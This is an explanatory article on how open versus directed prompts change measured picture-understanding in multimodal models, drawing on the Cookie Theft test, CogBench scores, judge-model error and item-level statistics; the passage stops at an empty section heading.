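# Spontaneous and directed prompting: how the way of asking changes what multimodal models appear able to do

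## Two ways of asking a model about a picture

A multimodal model is an AI system that takes pictures, and sometimes video or sound, together with text, and answers in text. How much of a picture it appears to understand depends partly on the prompt, which is the text given with the picture, including any standing instructions. A model asked to describe a scene often lists the people and objects correctly, and when asked a question about the same scene, it can say who the people are to each other or why something has gone wrong. Anyone assessing the model's abilities has to decide what each of these answers is evidence for.

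The Cookie Theft picture, a black-and-white drawing of a kitchen, has become the standard example. As *Spatio-Semantic Graphs From Picture Description* describes it, a mother stands at the sink absentmindedly drying dishes while the water overflows onto the floor. Behind her, her son stands on a wobbly stool and steals cookies from a jar for himself and his sister, who holds out her hand.

Suppose a model receives this drawing with the request "Describe this image in detail" and answers that a woman is drying a plate, a boy is standing on a stool, a girl is reaching up and there is water on the floor. All of that is right, and the theft is missing. Suppose the same model then receives the question "What do the children intend, and do they want the woman to notice?" and answers that they are sneaking cookies behind their mother's back. The open request is a spontaneous prompt: it does not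 name what the evaluator is scoring. The question is a directed prompt, a request that names the aspect wanted, either as a single question or as a list of aspects. The theft itself is a high-level interpretation, a conclusion that goes beyond listing visible things. (The second half of that question already hints at secrecy, so the model may owe part of its success to the person who wrote it.)

### From a picture and a prompt to an answer

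In the most common design, a neural network called a vision encoder divides the picture into small patches and turns each patch into a list of numbers. Other software splits the prompt into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a list of numbers. A language model takes both sequences and calculates how likely each token in its vocabulary is to come next. The software picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation until the answer ends. *Investigating the Development of Task-Oriented Communication in Vision-Language Models* (2026) describes Alibaba's Qwen2-VL and Mistral's Pixtral as vision encoders joined to a language model. It describes OpenAI's GPT-4o, which also writes its answer token by token, as a single network trained on text, images and sound together.

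The prompt therefore affects the choice of every token. After "Describe this image in detail", the likely continuations resemble descriptions in the model's training data. After a question about intentions, the answer is unlikely to begin with a sentence about the curtains. The answer may leave out some of the information that the network has extracted from the picture. The software also usually picks tokens with some randomness, so the same prompt can produce different answers. For that reason, Wen, Madinei and Eckstein (2026), in *Revealing the Gap in Human and VLM Scene Description*, collected five descriptions of each picture from every model they tested.

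To compare answers, researchers use a benchmark: a fixed set of test items with a fixed rule for marking them. The score is the number that the rule yields. CogBench, the benchmark that Song, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *A Cognitive Evaluation Benchmark of Image Reasoning and Description*, built around the Cookie Theft idea, has 251 story-like pictures, the original drawing among them. For each picture, three annotators wrote down the conclusions that a viewer could draw and the observations behind them. The mother is busy with the dishes, the boy is on a stool behind her, the girl is shushing him and he is reaching into the jar; so the children are stealing cookies. The merged list holds 2,243 such items, about nine per picture. A judge model, meaning a language model that marks answers (here GPT-4), then decides for each item whether the description contains it. The score is

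score = items found in the descriptions ÷ items on the annotators' list.

A description that contains four of ten listed items scores 40%. Statisticians call this measure recall. It does not penalize false alarms, which are reports of things that are not in the picture, such as an invented grandmother in the kitchen, or that do not follow from it.

### What clinicians learn from an open request

The drawing comes from the Boston Diagnostic Aphasia Examination, a test of language disorders that Harold Goodglass and Edith Kaplan developed. Its first edition dates from 1972, according to Le Moyne College's notes on language tests. Cummings (2019), in *Describing the cookie theft picture*, writes that this picture has come to dominate clinical settings more than any other task of its kind.

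The clinician says "Tell me everything you see going on in this picture" and then lets the person talk. DementiaBank, an archive of recordings from people with dementia and healthy volunteers, publishes a script for the task. If the person is silent for ten seconds, the examiner says "Take a look and tell me what's happening in the picture." If the person produces fewer than two utterances, the examiner asks whether there is anything else. The examiner never mentions the boy, the jar or the water in these follow-ups. In practice, examiners sometimes intervene more than this script allows. In the English and Spanish recordings used in *Automated Speech Markers of Alzheimer Dementia*, they also stepped in when a speaker stopped without mentioning central details.

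The examiner holds back from asking questions because an unaided description draws on several abilities at once. The speaker has to scan the scene, find the words, put them in order and infer how the people and events are related. Asking "Why is the boy on the stool?" would do some of this for the speaker by picking out the boy as important. Cummings found that the recurrent impairments in descriptions by people with Alzheimer's disease are mostly pragmatic, meaning they concern the use of language in context more than grammar. *Evaluating large language model performance and reliability in scoring picture description tasks* reports that people in the early stages of the disease also take longer over the picture and leave out content.

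Song and colleagues print two picture descriptions from DementiaBank. A healthy man of 75 said that the boy "is stealing cookies out of the jar" and that the mother was washing dishes but "preoccupied" and paying no attention to her kids. A woman of 66 with probable Alzheimer's disease said that they were baking, that the little boy was standing on a crooked chair and that "the lady has water running out of her sink". Calling her "mother" rather than "lady" identifies her relationship to the children. Song and colleagues also contrast "stealing" with the more neutral "taking", since stealing implies that the children lack permission. The 66-year-old used neither word and did not mention a theft, saying instead that the cookies were coming down.

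The two speakers do differ, but less clearly than it first seems. The woman also interpreted the picture when she called the towel dangerous and spoke of accidents, and her "baking" is a guess about the whole scene, apparently a wrong one. Song and colleagues credit the man with explaining the theft by the mother's inattention, but he mentions the two facts without saying "because" and leaves the listener to connect them. Two speakers can only illustrate what clinicians listen for. Judging whether an omission means anything requires knowing what healthy people leave out.

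Berube, Nonnemacher and colleagues, in *Stealing Cookies in the Twenty-First Century*, collected such figures in 2019 with an updated drawing, in which the father washes up and the mother mows over the flowers while talking on her phone. Fifty healthy adults had 90 seconds each and no cues. Thirty-three of them said "mother" or "mom", and 12 said "woman" or "lady". Only 19 mentioned that anyone was distracted or oblivious. The researchers counted 96 content units, concepts that at least three of the fifty had mentioned, and the average healthy speaker produced 33.5 of them. So a healthy adult who does her best volunteers about a third of what the group volunteers between them. The test still separates people well, because speakers with aphasia after a stroke averaged 7.2 units. But it does so by comparing totals under one instruction, and a single missing item proves very little. (Berube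 and colleagues also counted "getting", "grabbing" and "stealing" as the same unit, so their scoring would not register the distinction between taking and stealing at all.)

A picture suits this kind of comparison because its contents are fixed. Boschi, Catricalà and colleagues (2017), in *Connected Speech in Neurodegenerative Language Disorders*, call picture descriptions semi-spontaneous speech because speakers choose their own words but the drawing limits what they can say. A scorer can therefore count the correct pieces of information. An interview about someone's family is freer but much harder to score, because the scorer doesn't know what the speaker left out.

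Clinical tests also use directed prompts. In the Boston Naming Test, people name 60 pictures, each with a multiple-choice version on the back, according to TalkBank's *Boston Naming Test Instructions*. Le Moyne College describes a naming test in which a person who has not found the word within 20 seconds can hear how it begins, for example "t" for "tricycle". Recording only the unaided answer would not distinguish people who succeed with the cue from people who fail even with it.

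### Carrying the test over to models

Song and colleagues gave models an open prompt, "Describe this image in detail". In a separate, directed prompt, they asked for the story in the picture, with reasoning about time and place, the characters' roles and relationships, the events and their causes, what might happen next and what the characters feel. This prompt names the kinds of content to cover without giving any particular answer.

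An open description from a model cannot automatically be interpreted in the same way as one from a patient. A clinician can compare a patient's words with those of healthy people who heard the same instruction and understood it in roughly the same way. What a model includes in a detailed description depends on its training and differs measurably from what people include. Wen and colleagues used an image editor to remove one object at a time from 307 scenes, then measured how much the descriptions changed. Across 19 models, the size of the missing object affected the change more than it did in human descriptions, and whether the object was a person affected it less. They suspect that training data play a part, since internet captions tend to cover whatever fills the frame, but they leave the cause open. They also note that models might either mention people too seldom or report people who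 are no longer there. The study dates from May 2026, so the difference is not limited to older systems.

A study in the medical journal BMJ gave several 2024 chatbots tests for cognitive impairment, including the Cookie Theft picture. In the passage that Language Log's *Age against the machine* quotes, the researchers report that every chatbot interpreted parts of the scene correctly but none expressed concern about the boy who is about to fall, and they compare this to the loss of empathy in frontotemporal dementia. The omission is weak evidence for that comparison. A model might not mention the danger unprompted but name it at once if asked, and a model can also report that the boy is falling without expressing concern. The journal's publisher, BMJ Group (2024), noted in its press release that the researchers acknowledge essential differences between brains and language models.

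### What a model says, what it says when asked, and what it could say

A model's spontaneous-directed gap is *D* − *S*, where *S* is its score under a spontaneous prompt and *D* is its score under a directed prompt. Both scores use the same pictures and the same scoring rule. Anyone with access to the model can measure them.

Neither number is the most the model could do. Elicitation is any effort to bring out a model's ability, whether by wording, examples, thinking time, tools or further training. Elicited capability is what tests have shown a model to do under a stated elicitation method, so *S* and *D* both describe elicited capability, each under its own prompt. Latent capability is what the model could do under some suitable method, whether or not anyone has tried it. If *L* stands for the best score that any suitable method would reach, then

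*L* ≥ max(*S*, *D*).

Test results give only a lower bound on *L*. If the model succeeds under any suitable method, *L* must be at least as high as that result. A failure shows only that one method failed. To establish an upper bound, an evaluator would have to try every suitable method, and there is always another wording or worked example to try.

The two versions of the CogBench paper show how an open prompt can understate what a model can do. In the first version, Song, Wu and colleagues (2024) used only the open prompt, and GPT-4o scored 43%. This meant that the model could supply at least 43% of the listed conclusions, but a reader might have taken the figure for its limit. The 2025 version added the directed prompt. The open score was almost unchanged at 42.7%, but the directed score was 56.5%, which raised the known minimum by almost 14 percentage points. The paper gives a ceiling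 only for the test itself, on which the annotators' own reference descriptions scored 93.2% under the same marking.

The lower bound holds only if the score reflects what the model got from the picture. A question that gives away its answer will inflate *D*, and so will a lenient judge or lucky guesses on a multiple-choice test, where chance alone earns 25% with four options. If someone tries fifty prompts and reports the best result, that result will also partly reflect luck. It is also hard to define "suitable", because enough further training can give a model an ability it did not have before. Where to draw the line between revealing an ability and creating one depends partly on which philosophical account of capability one accepts.

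Given these definitions, an evaluator can start by running both prompts on the same pictures with the same scoring rule, which gives *S*, *D* and the gap. She then checks that the directed questions don't give away their answers, for instance by asking them without the picture. Next she varies the wording, because a gap that disappears when the wording changes is poor evidence about the model. If the open descriptions still leave something out, she looks for the reason. The model may have failed to detect the stool, detected it but drawn no conclusion, or drawn the conclusion and not mentioned it. Any claim she then makes should name the model, pictures, prompts and scoring rule behind it.

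## Running the same pictures under both prompts

CogBench is a good example of the first step. Song and colleagues gave both prompts to 17 models and marked all the answers against the same list of conclusions. Fifteen are open models that anyone can download, such as InstructBLIP-7B and Qwen2-VL-7B ("7B" means seven billion adjustable numbers). The other two are OpenAI's GPT-4V and GPT-4o. The models date from 2023 and 2024, so the scores are old, but the procedure is easy to repeat.

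### The list, the prompts and the marking

Song and colleagues collected the pictures by hand from Pinterest. Most are paintings or drawings, which tend to hold more story clues than photographs. The merged list includes most of the conclusions that at least two of the three annotators wrote, plus others that seemed reasonable. Song and colleagues dropped any picture that the three annotators understood very differently, so the list favours conclusions that viewers agree on.

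The 2,243 conclusions fall into eight kinds. Four concern the setting and the people: a special time such as a holiday, the location, a character's role (such as doctor) and the relationship between characters. The other four are events, links between events ("The sink is overflowing because the mother left the tap on"), what will happen next, and what the characters feel or think.

The open prompt, "Describe this image in detail", mentions none of the eight kinds. The directed prompt asks for "the story depicted in the image", and its topics closely follow those kinds, including "what might happen next".

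GPT-4, the judge model, receives the description and the list but not the picture. It is instructed to check whether the description mentions each point, without working out whether the point would follow from it. Other wordings count, so "The woman is playing with her son" earns the mark for "The woman is the mother of the boy." For a link between events, the description must mention the events and make the causal connection clear. For the other seven kinds, it only needs to state the conclusion, not the clues behind it.

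Objects have a separate score. Software extracts the nouns from a description, turns each into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and compares it with the 2,670 objects on the annotators' lists. An object counts as found if the similarity is above 0.6.

Anyone repeating the procedure should start a new conversation for each prompt. Otherwise the list of topics may still be in the model's input when it writes the open description. The model version, the picture files and the limit on answer length should also stay the same. Ideally the judge would not know which prompt produced a description, although they can tell from a heading such as "Mental States of Characters".

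### What the directed prompt added

GPT-4o's overall score rose from 42.7% to 56.5%. Song and colleagues published percentages for each kind, and multiplying these by the item counts gives the number of conclusions found.

| Kind of conclusion | Items on the list | Found under the open prompt | Found under the directed prompt | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Special time | 47 | 18 (38.3%) | 24 (51.1%) | +6 |
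| Location | 177 | 141 (79.7%) | 146 (82.5%) | +5 |
| Character's role | 106 | 54 (50.9%) | 66 (62.3%) | +12 |
| Relationship | 263 | 77 (29.3%) | 193 (73.4%) | +116 |
| Event | 701 | 296 (42.2%) | 342 (48.8%) | +46 |
| Link between events | 425 | 179 (42.1%) | 215 (50.6%) | +36 |
| Next event | 107 | 12 (11.2%) | 37 (34.6%) | +25 |
| Mental state | 417 | 180 (43.2%) | 244 (58.5%) | +64 |
| All | 2,243 | 957 (42.7%) | 1,267 (56.5%) | +310 |

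The directed prompt brought out 310 more conclusions, or a little over one per picture. Relationships account for 116 of these, or 37% of the gain, though they make up only 12% of the list. With relationships excluded, GPT-4o's score would have risen from 44.4% to 54.2%, a gap between the spontaneous and directed prompts of just under 10 points instead of almost 14. Because the size of the overall gap depends on how many items of each kind the annotators happened to write, an evaluator should report the kinds separately.

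The relationship scores also show how little the open prompt can reveal about differences between models. Under that prompt all 17 models scored between 18.3% and 34.2% on relationships, and InstructBLIP-7B, one of the weakest models in the study, scored 30.0%, slightly more than GPT-4o. Under the directed prompt InstructBLIP-7B reached 41.1% and GPT-4o reached 73.4%. A reader who had only the open scores would conclude that GPT-4o was no better at working out who people are to each other. (Even 73.4% is closer to the practical maximum than it looks, since the annotators' own reference descriptions earned only 81.4% on relationships.)

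The open scores on relationships are also rather unstable. In the 2024 version of the paper, Song and colleagues reported 37% for GPT-4o and 24% for GPT-4V under the same open prompt. In the 2025 version, GPT-4o scored 29.3% and GPT-4V scored 34.2%, reversing their order. The paper doesn't explain the change. A rise of 44 points is far larger than these shifts, but a five-point difference between two models may not be meaningful.

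The directed prompt did little or nothing to help several open models find events. Four of them, including Qwen2-VL-7B and both versions of LLaVA-v1.5, found slightly fewer events under it, and one showed no change. Qwen2-VL-7B's score fell from 25.1% to 23.8% on events but rose from 19.4% to 53.2% on relationships. Of the 105 conclusions it gained overall, 89 were about relationships.

Song and colleagues take the small gains on events as further evidence that open models, unlike GPT-4o, struggle to understand events. The low scores support this for the weakest models, such as LLaVA-v1.5-7B, which found fewer than 9% of the events under either prompt. But GPT-4o gained only 6.6 points on events, against 4.9 for the open model LLaVA-OV-7B-Chat. The two models differ mainly in their starting scores, 42.2% and 25.5%. The gains may be small because "events" is a less helpful hint than "relationships".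 There are only a few common relationships to choose from, such as mother and son or husband and wife, whereas being told to mention events does little to narrow down which event the picture shows.

But ten of the 17 models named fewer of the listed objects under the directed prompt. GPT-4V's object score fell from 62.9% to 56.5%, or about 170 objects, and Qwen2-VL-7B's fell from 66.3% to 59.6%. GPT-4o named about 45 fewer objects, while LLaVA-OV-7B-Chat named about 130 more. Song and colleagues call this measure the Recognition Score and suggest that some models concentrated on reasoning and overlooked the objects. "Mention score" would be a better name. GPT-4V had named more of the objects in the same pictures under the open prompt, so its lower score under the directed prompt is poor evidence that it could no longer recognize them. Listing topics in the prompt does not always raise the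 scores for those topics either. GPT-4V also got seven fewer locations, and on another benchmark, CaptionQA, listing topics lowered the overall score.

### The same conclusions as multiple-choice questions

Song and colleagues also turned the list into 2,577 four-option questions. GPT-4 drafted them, and people revised the ones that were too easy. GPT-4o answered 77.1% correctly, and five volunteers averaged 95.3%.

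On next events, GPT-4o scored 11.2% under the open prompt, 34.6% under the directed prompt and 83.7% on multiple choice. Choosing the likeliest of four futures is a different task from thinking of one, so the three scores don't show a single ability emerging in stages. The multiple-choice options include the right answer, and a guesser would get a quarter of the questions right, so that score needs a correction for guessing. The multiple-choice test also has 135 questions on next events, while the list has 107 items.

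The format also changes which model looks better. On relationships, the open model InternVL2-26B scored higher than GPT-4o on multiple choice (78.2% to 68.5%) but lower in directed descriptions (54.0% to 73.4%). Song and colleagues noticed a similar mismatch for LLaVA-v1.6-34B and gave it as a reason for keeping both tasks. Neither set of scores establishes whether InternVL2-26B or GPT-4o is better at inferring relationships in general.

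### How far the authors' reading holds

Song and colleagues conclude that models may grasp some of the high-level content but "cannot spontaneously generate comprehensive descriptions" unless the prompt is right. The scores support the claim that models grasp some of this content. GPT-4o can name 193 relationships on request, so most of the 186 it missed under the open prompt were within its ability. "Cannot" is harder to defend, because the open prompt didn't indicate that relationships and motives would count. "Describe this image in detail" could reasonably be read as a request for colours, clothes and furniture.

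The directed prompt adds a statement that the picture has a story, a request for reasoning and a list of the topics that earn marks. It probably also makes the answers much longer. Song and colleagues do not report lengths, but they report BLEU-1, roughly the share of a description's words that also occur in the annotators' reference. For GPT-4o it fell from 0.332 to 0.145, as expected if the descriptions grew while the reference stayed the same. A longer answer has more chances to mention a listed item. A third prompt requesting the story without listing the topics would have helped to separate these effects.

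Habit may also explain the omissions. *Asymmetric Idiosyncrasies in Multimodal Models* (2026) describes a small text classifier that learned to identify which of four models had written a caption, with 99.5% accuracy across three open prompts that ranged from "Describe the image" to a request for everything visible. Each model evidently has its own style, and an open description reflects that style as well as the picture. Some of the style may come from people. *Scale Can't Overcome Pragmatics* (2026) argues that people leave certain things out of captions, such as what happens next, unless they are told to include them.

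### False alarms cost nothing

CogBench's score measures recall, so wrong inferences do not lower it. Song and colleagues give an example of GPT-4o's response to the directed prompt. The picture shows a man reading a newspaper in a phone booth, where he has gone to get out of the wind on a freezing day. Two women outside are annoyed with him. GPT-4o wrote roughly 400 words describing a man enjoying a phone call and two women startled, perhaps by something they have overheard, and said he might finish the call without noticing the commotion.

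The answer scored 30%, and would have scored the same without any of the invented phone call. A model can therefore raise its expected score by offering several guesses, and the directed prompt encourages this by asking what might happen next. The annotators had to list only next events with a very high probability, but the model's answers have no such restriction.

Measuring the cost requires a second number, precision, which is the share of the model's reports that are right. Indukuri, Eskandari and colleagues (2026), in *Hazard or Anomaly?*, measured both when they told models what to look for. Their pictures showed scenes that were safe, merely unusual, hazardous, or both unusual and hazardous, in equal numbers. Google's Gemini 3 Flash, guided through the task step by step, found 96% of the hazardous scenes. Its precision was 73%, which means that it also called about a third of the harmless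 scenes hazardous. With four worked examples in place of the steps, recall fell to 88% and precision rose to 82%. A recall-only score would have ranked the step-by-step prompt first. (A program that called every scene hazardous would have had a recall of 100% and a precision of 50%.)

This was a classification task, so its false-alarm rates do not carry over to CogBench. To measure precision for picture descriptions, an evaluator would have to extract every inference in a description and have people check each one against the picture. Checking the inferences against the annotators' list would not be enough, because the list may omit sensible conclusions. Without those human checks, we can't tell how many errors came with GPT-4o's 310 extra conclusions.

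### Errors by the judge

Song and colleagues marked the items for 20 pictures by hand and found that GPT-4 agreed with them 83.3% of the time. The next best method they tried, GPT-3.5, agreed 80.7% of the time. If those pictures had the usual nine items each, they marked about 180 items, and GPT-4 disagreed with them on about 30.

What this does to the gap depends on whether the judge makes the same errors under both prompts. Suppose a description contains a share *p* of the listed items. Let *m* be the share of those items that the judge misses, and *f* the share of absent items that it credits by mistake. Then

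reported score = *p*(1 − *m*) + (1 − *p*)*f*.

If *m* and *f* are the same under both prompts, subtracting one reported score from the other gives

reported gap = (1 − *m* − *f*) × true gap.

Evenly spread errors make the gap look smaller than it is. With both error rates at 16.7%, the bracket is about two thirds, so a reported gap of 13.8 points would correspond to a true gap of nearly 21.

If the judge's error rates differ between the two prompts, the scores can differ even when the descriptions contain the same share of the items. Suppose that share is 40% under either prompt, and the judge misses 10% of those items both times. It wrongly credits 5% of the absent items in the open descriptions and 15% in the directed ones, perhaps because the longer text offers more near matches. The reported scores would be 39% and 45%. Such a bias is plausible, since Huang, Yan and colleagues (2026)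 warn in *CapProbe* that judge models tend to favour longer or more fluent text, although they are referring to judges that give an overall grade rather than a yes or no for each item.

The paper does not specify whether the published 83.3% covers both prompts together or only one. An evaluator should check a sample from each prompt and report *m* and *f* separately. Judge errors could plausibly account for some of the smaller differences in the CogBench results, but they are very unlikely to explain a rise from 77 relationships to 193.

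### The missing human comparison

CogBench compares models with people only on the multiple-choice questions. The five volunteers, who had bachelor's degrees and were aged 20 to 30, did not describe the pictures under either prompt.

The reference descriptions scored 93.2%, but that score doesn't measure spontaneous description, because the annotators had more direction than any model received. Song and colleagues had them work through the eight kinds of conclusion one at a time and then write a description that included all of them. The annotators' conclusions also became the marking list, so their descriptions were bound to score well. Nobody knows what an unprepared person would score after hearing only "Describe this image in detail." The score could be well below 93%, since the healthy adults whom Berube and colleagues tested volunteered about a third of what the group mentioned between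 them. Until someone measures this, we can't say that GPT-4o, at 42.7%, falls short of people at spontaneous description.

### Comparing the two prompts item by item

The two total scores don't show how many items changed. Because both prompts use the same items, an evaluator can sort each item into one of four groups. The invented numbers below describe a test with 100 pictures and one relationship to find in each.

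| | Found under the directed prompt | Missed under the directed prompt | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Found under the open prompt | 32 | 6 | 38 |
| Missed under the open prompt | 24 | 38 | 62 |
| Total | 56 | 44 | 100 |

The open score is 38% and the directed score is 56%. The 18-point gap comes entirely from the 30 items that the model found under only one prompt, 24 with the directed prompt and 6 with the open one. The 32 items it found under both prompts and the 38 it missed under both don't show which prompt works better.

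McNemar's test uses only the disagreements. If the prompts were equally good, each disagreement would be like a coin toss, and about 15 of the 30 would favour each prompt. With *b* for the items found only under the directed prompt and *c* for those found only under the open prompt, the test statistic is

(*b* − *c*)² ÷ (*b* + *c*) = 18² ÷ 30 = 10.8.

Values above 3.84 would occur less than 5% of the time if the prompts were equally good, so 10.8 is fairly strong evidence of a difference. When *b* + *c* is below about 25, calculating the coin-toss probability exactly is better. The exact probability for 24 against 6 is about 0.0014.

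The same two totals can arise in a very different way. Suppose the model found 10 items under both prompts, 46 only under the directed prompt and 28 only under the open one. The scores are still 38% and 56%, but the statistic drops to 18² ÷ 74 = 4.4. Under the directed prompt, the model now misses 28 of the 38 items it found under the open one. Pooling the two answers would give 84 items, compared with 62 in the first case. An evaluator who wants to know what the model can do should look at the pooled figure as well as the gap, but pooling also combines the lucky guesses and false alarms from both prompts.

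Some items will change even when the prompt stays the same, because models' outputs are partly random. Running the open prompt twice and making the same table shows how many. If 20 items differ between two runs of one prompt, then 30 differences between two prompts are weaker evidence that the prompt matters than they first appear, although they still count as evidence if a large majority change in the same direction.

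Song and colleagues published only totals, which give *b* − *c* but not *b* + *c*. This matters little for GPT-4o. If the directed prompt brought out every conclusion that the spontaneous one did, then *b* = 310, *c* = 0 and the statistic is 310. If the two prompts never brought out the same conclusion, then *b* = 1,267, *c* = 957 and the statistic is still 43. For Qwen2-VL-7B, which found nine fewer events under the directed prompt, the statistic could be anywhere from 0.2 to 9. This small drop may be a real effect or chance, and we would need the item-by-item marks to tell which.

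These calculations treat every item as independent, but CogBench's items are not. The nine or so items for a picture all depend on one description, so a model that mistakes the theft for baking will miss several of them together. The usual remedy is to resample whole pictures. The evaluator draws 251 pictures at random from the 251, allowing repeats, recalculates the gap, and does this thousands of times. The middle 95% of the results gives a range for the gap. Murlidaran and Eckstein (2026), in *Evolution of Accuracy and Visual-Cognitive Errors in a Decade of Vision-Language AI*, resampled their pictures 10,000 times. They also adjusted their thresholds for the number of comparisons. CogBench would need the same adjustment, because 17 models and eight kinds make 136 comparisons, about seven of which would pass the 5% threshold by chance alone.

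### Results on newer models

As of December 2026, no published study seems to have run both CogBench prompts on models released in 2026. Several recent studies cover part of the question.

Murlidaran and Eckstein tested GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3, both from late 2025, on 100 film frames that require some social reasoning. They asked for one sentence in response to the prompt "Make your best guess of what might be happening in this scene". They then scored each answer by how close it was in meaning to the best of 20 human descriptions, chosen by a vote of 50 other people. The models scored close to the top-ranked of the remaining human descriptions, and multimodal models did similarly well on 100 pictures that had never been online. GPT-4o's 48.8% on events may therefore be a poor guide to what newer models can do when asked. The study doesn't test what models mention without being asked, because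 its only prompt already requests an interpretation. Its task is also easier, since an answer only has to match the gist of one good sentence rather than supply nine separate conclusions.

*MemEye* (2026) comes closer to a comparison of two prompts. It tests whether captions can replace pictures when an AI agent has to remember what it saw. Answers to the benchmark's more demanding questions scored 0.194 lower when they were based on generic captions by OpenAI's GPT-5.2 than when they were based on the pictures. When the captioning prompt was adapted to the task and included a request for details that a generic caption might omit, the shortfall shrank to 0.041. So about four fifths of what looked like a limit of captions came from how they were requested. The comparison used 80 questions, and the new captions were two to three times as long, so here too the effect of naming the content can't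 be separated from the effect of length.

Huang and colleagues' test of detailed captions, published in August 2026, distinguishes omissions from errors. A language model reads only the caption and answers about 74 multiple-choice questions per picture, with "uncertain" as an option. An answer of "uncertain" suggests that the caption left the fact out, and a wrong answer suggests that the caption described it incorrectly. Captions by the 13 models in the study differed widely in how many of the questions they covered. The questions concern visible facts such as colours, positions and actions, so they barely test whether captions describe motives or relationships.

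The effect of the captioning prompt in *MemEye* suggests that recent models can still report more than they do in response to an open request, but nobody seems to have measured the gap for story-level conclusions. Rerunning CogBench would take little effort. The main obstacle is that its pictures and annotations have been public since 2024, so newer models may have seen them in training. *Generating Storytelling Images with Rich Chains-of-Reasoning* (Song, Jia and colleagues, 2025) offers one source of new pictures. A language model invents a single-moment story that covers seven of CogBench's eight kinds (all except next events), and an image generator draws it. People would still have to annotate the finished pictures, since the generator may fail to draw a clue the story depends on.

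## Choosing between an open request, a list of aspects and single questions

CogBench directed its models with a list of topics to cover and with multiple-choice questions about one conclusion at a time. The two forms differ in how much of the answer they reveal, how much work they take and what a failure means.

For the Cookie Theft picture, the open request would be "Describe this image in detail." A list of aspects might be "Describe this image, covering how the people are related, what each of them is doing and why, and what may happen next." A single question would be "How is the woman related to the children?"

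An open request needs only one answer per picture. It is also the only form that measures what a model mentions without being asked about it, because it gives no hint about what will be marked. However, omissions are hard to interpret, and marking takes effort because a judge has to search free text for every item on the checklist.

A list of aspects also takes only one answer per picture, and it gives the model the topics to cover. But that one answer has to cover every topic, so the model may write only a sentence with little detail about each. Some topics, such as what may happen next, also encourage guessing.

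A single question leaves little doubt about what the evaluator wants, and a short answer is easy to mark. But it can't show what the model would have mentioned unprompted, and it often reveals a fact, since asking how the woman is related to the children implies that she is. A benchmark with 50 questions per picture also needs 50 requests, where a description needs one. Putting all 50 into one conversation reduces the work, but a question like "Why is the boy hiding the cookies from his mother?" then reveals the answers to several others.

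### Facts that a model can give when asked but leaves out of its caption

*CAPability* (Liu, Xie and colleagues, 2025) compared captions with single questions on nearly 11,000 images and videos. It scored 12 dimensions: nine for images (object type, object number, colour, position relative to another object, scene, camera angle, written text, style and character identity) and three more for videos (actions, events and camera movement). Object number was tested separately on images and videos, giving 13 sets of results, each based on roughly 1,000 items. No dimension covers motives or relationships between people, so the benchmark mostly concerns visible details.

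Each picture or video has one item to find, such as a cup that is blue and white. For objects, actions and written text, software picked the item at random from a list that other models had compiled, and people checked it. GPT-4 Turbo judges whether the tested model's caption gets the item right, gets it wrong or doesn't mention it. Separately, the tested model answers a question about the same item, such as what colour the cup is.

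From the two results Liu and colleagues calculate a "know but cannot tell" rate. Let *a* be the number of items that the model gets right in both the answer and the caption, and *b* the number that it gets right only in the answer. Then

know-but-cannot-tell rate = *b* ÷ (*a* + *b*).

Suppose a model is shown 100 pictures of a cup and names the cup's colour correctly for 80 of them when asked. Its captions for those 80 pictures give the right colour 56 times, no colour 20 times and a wrong colour 4 times. The captions therefore lack the right colour in 24 of the 80 cases, a rate of 30%. If the captions also give the right colour for 5 of the 20 pictures where the model's answer was wrong, the captions score 61% and the answers 80%, a difference of 19 points. The rate is larger than this difference because it leaves out those 5 pictures and divides by 80 instead of 100.

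Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro had the lowest rate of the seven models, at 25.2%. GPT-4o's rate was 31.3% and that of the open model LLaVA-OneVision-72B was 41.3%, although both answered 67.2% of the questions correctly, averaged over the 13 sets. GPT-4o's captions got 56.5% of the items right and LLaVA-OneVision-72B's only 46.6%, a difference that a benchmark made only of questions would not have shown. All seven models date from 2024 or early 2025.

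The caption prompt that Liu and colleagues used was itself a list. It asked for each object's name, number, colour and position, then the scene, camera angle, style, any text and the name of any character, all in one paragraph. So the experiment doesn't quite fit their description of the rate as measuring what a model knows but does not say "automatically", without a specific question. GPT-4o left out or got wrong almost a third of what it could answer even though the prompt named the topics, which shows that a list can bring out much less than single questions do. The result doesn't measure how much an open request would have missed, because the experiment didn't include one.

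Part of the explanation may be that a single question is about one cup, whereas a list of aspects applies to every object in the kitchen. The first version of *What Is a Good Caption?* (Liu and colleagues, 2025) also reported how often captions mentioned each dimension at all. GPT-4o's captions gave a camera angle and a style for every picture, but they gave a colour for the chosen object in 73.5% of pictures and a number in 44.5%. A picture has one camera angle but may have dozens of coloured objects, too many for a caption of reasonable length to cover.

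The name "cannot tell" also covers captions that mention the item but get it wrong, as in all of GPT-4o's failures on camera angle. When the item is a kind of object, naming any object counts as a mention. A caption that describes a coat but leaves out the face mask therefore counts as wrong, even though it only omits the item. The same is probably true of actions, since GPT-4o's captions mentioned some action in 93.4% of the videos but the right one in only 51.3%.

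### How much of the rate is knowledge

Some of the correct answers are lucky guesses, which inflate the rate. The counting questions that Liu and colleagues print have four options, and GPT-4o answered 47.2% of those about pictures correctly. If it picks at random whenever it doesn't know, then the share *k* that it really knows satisfies

*k* + (1 − *k*) ÷ 4 = 0.472,

which gives *k* = 29.6%. Its captions had the right number for 30.0% of the pictures. So although GPT-4o's published rate for counting is 55.2%, there is little sign that it can count better when asked. The same correction for LLaVA-OneVision-72B gives 39.5%, against 24.6% in its captions, so that model does seem to count better than its captions suggest.

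Questions about colour have no options to choose from, which makes them better evidence. GPT-4o's rate there is 26.6% and LLaVA-OneVision-72B's is 39.6%.

Four of the 13 sets use yes-or-no questions that name the thing to find, such as whether a face mask appears in the image, and the answer to every printed example is "yes". This is a serious flaw in those questions, but it doesn't account for the average rates, which would be 32.5% for GPT-4o and 42.4% for LLaVA-OneVision-72B without those four sets.

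The rate also covers only items that the model got right when asked but not in its caption. Multiplying each published rate by the matching question accuracy gives the share of all items that fit this description, which averages about 18% for GPT-4o. The model got about another 8% right only in the caption. On style, its captions were right for 90.0% of the pictures and its answers for 79.3%. Single questions therefore don't always show a model at its best, and an evaluator who reports what a model "cannot tell" in a caption should also report what it got right in a caption but not when asked.

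(One pair of published figures must be a mistake. InternVL2.5-78B has a rate of 47.0% for style and 8.2% for characters. Its captions got the style wrong or left it out for only 17.2% of pictures, and it answered 82.5% of the style questions correctly, so the rate for style cannot exceed 21%. By similar arithmetic, the rate for characters must be at least 35%. The two numbers have probably changed places, which would leave the model's average as it is.)

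### Captions that have to replace the picture

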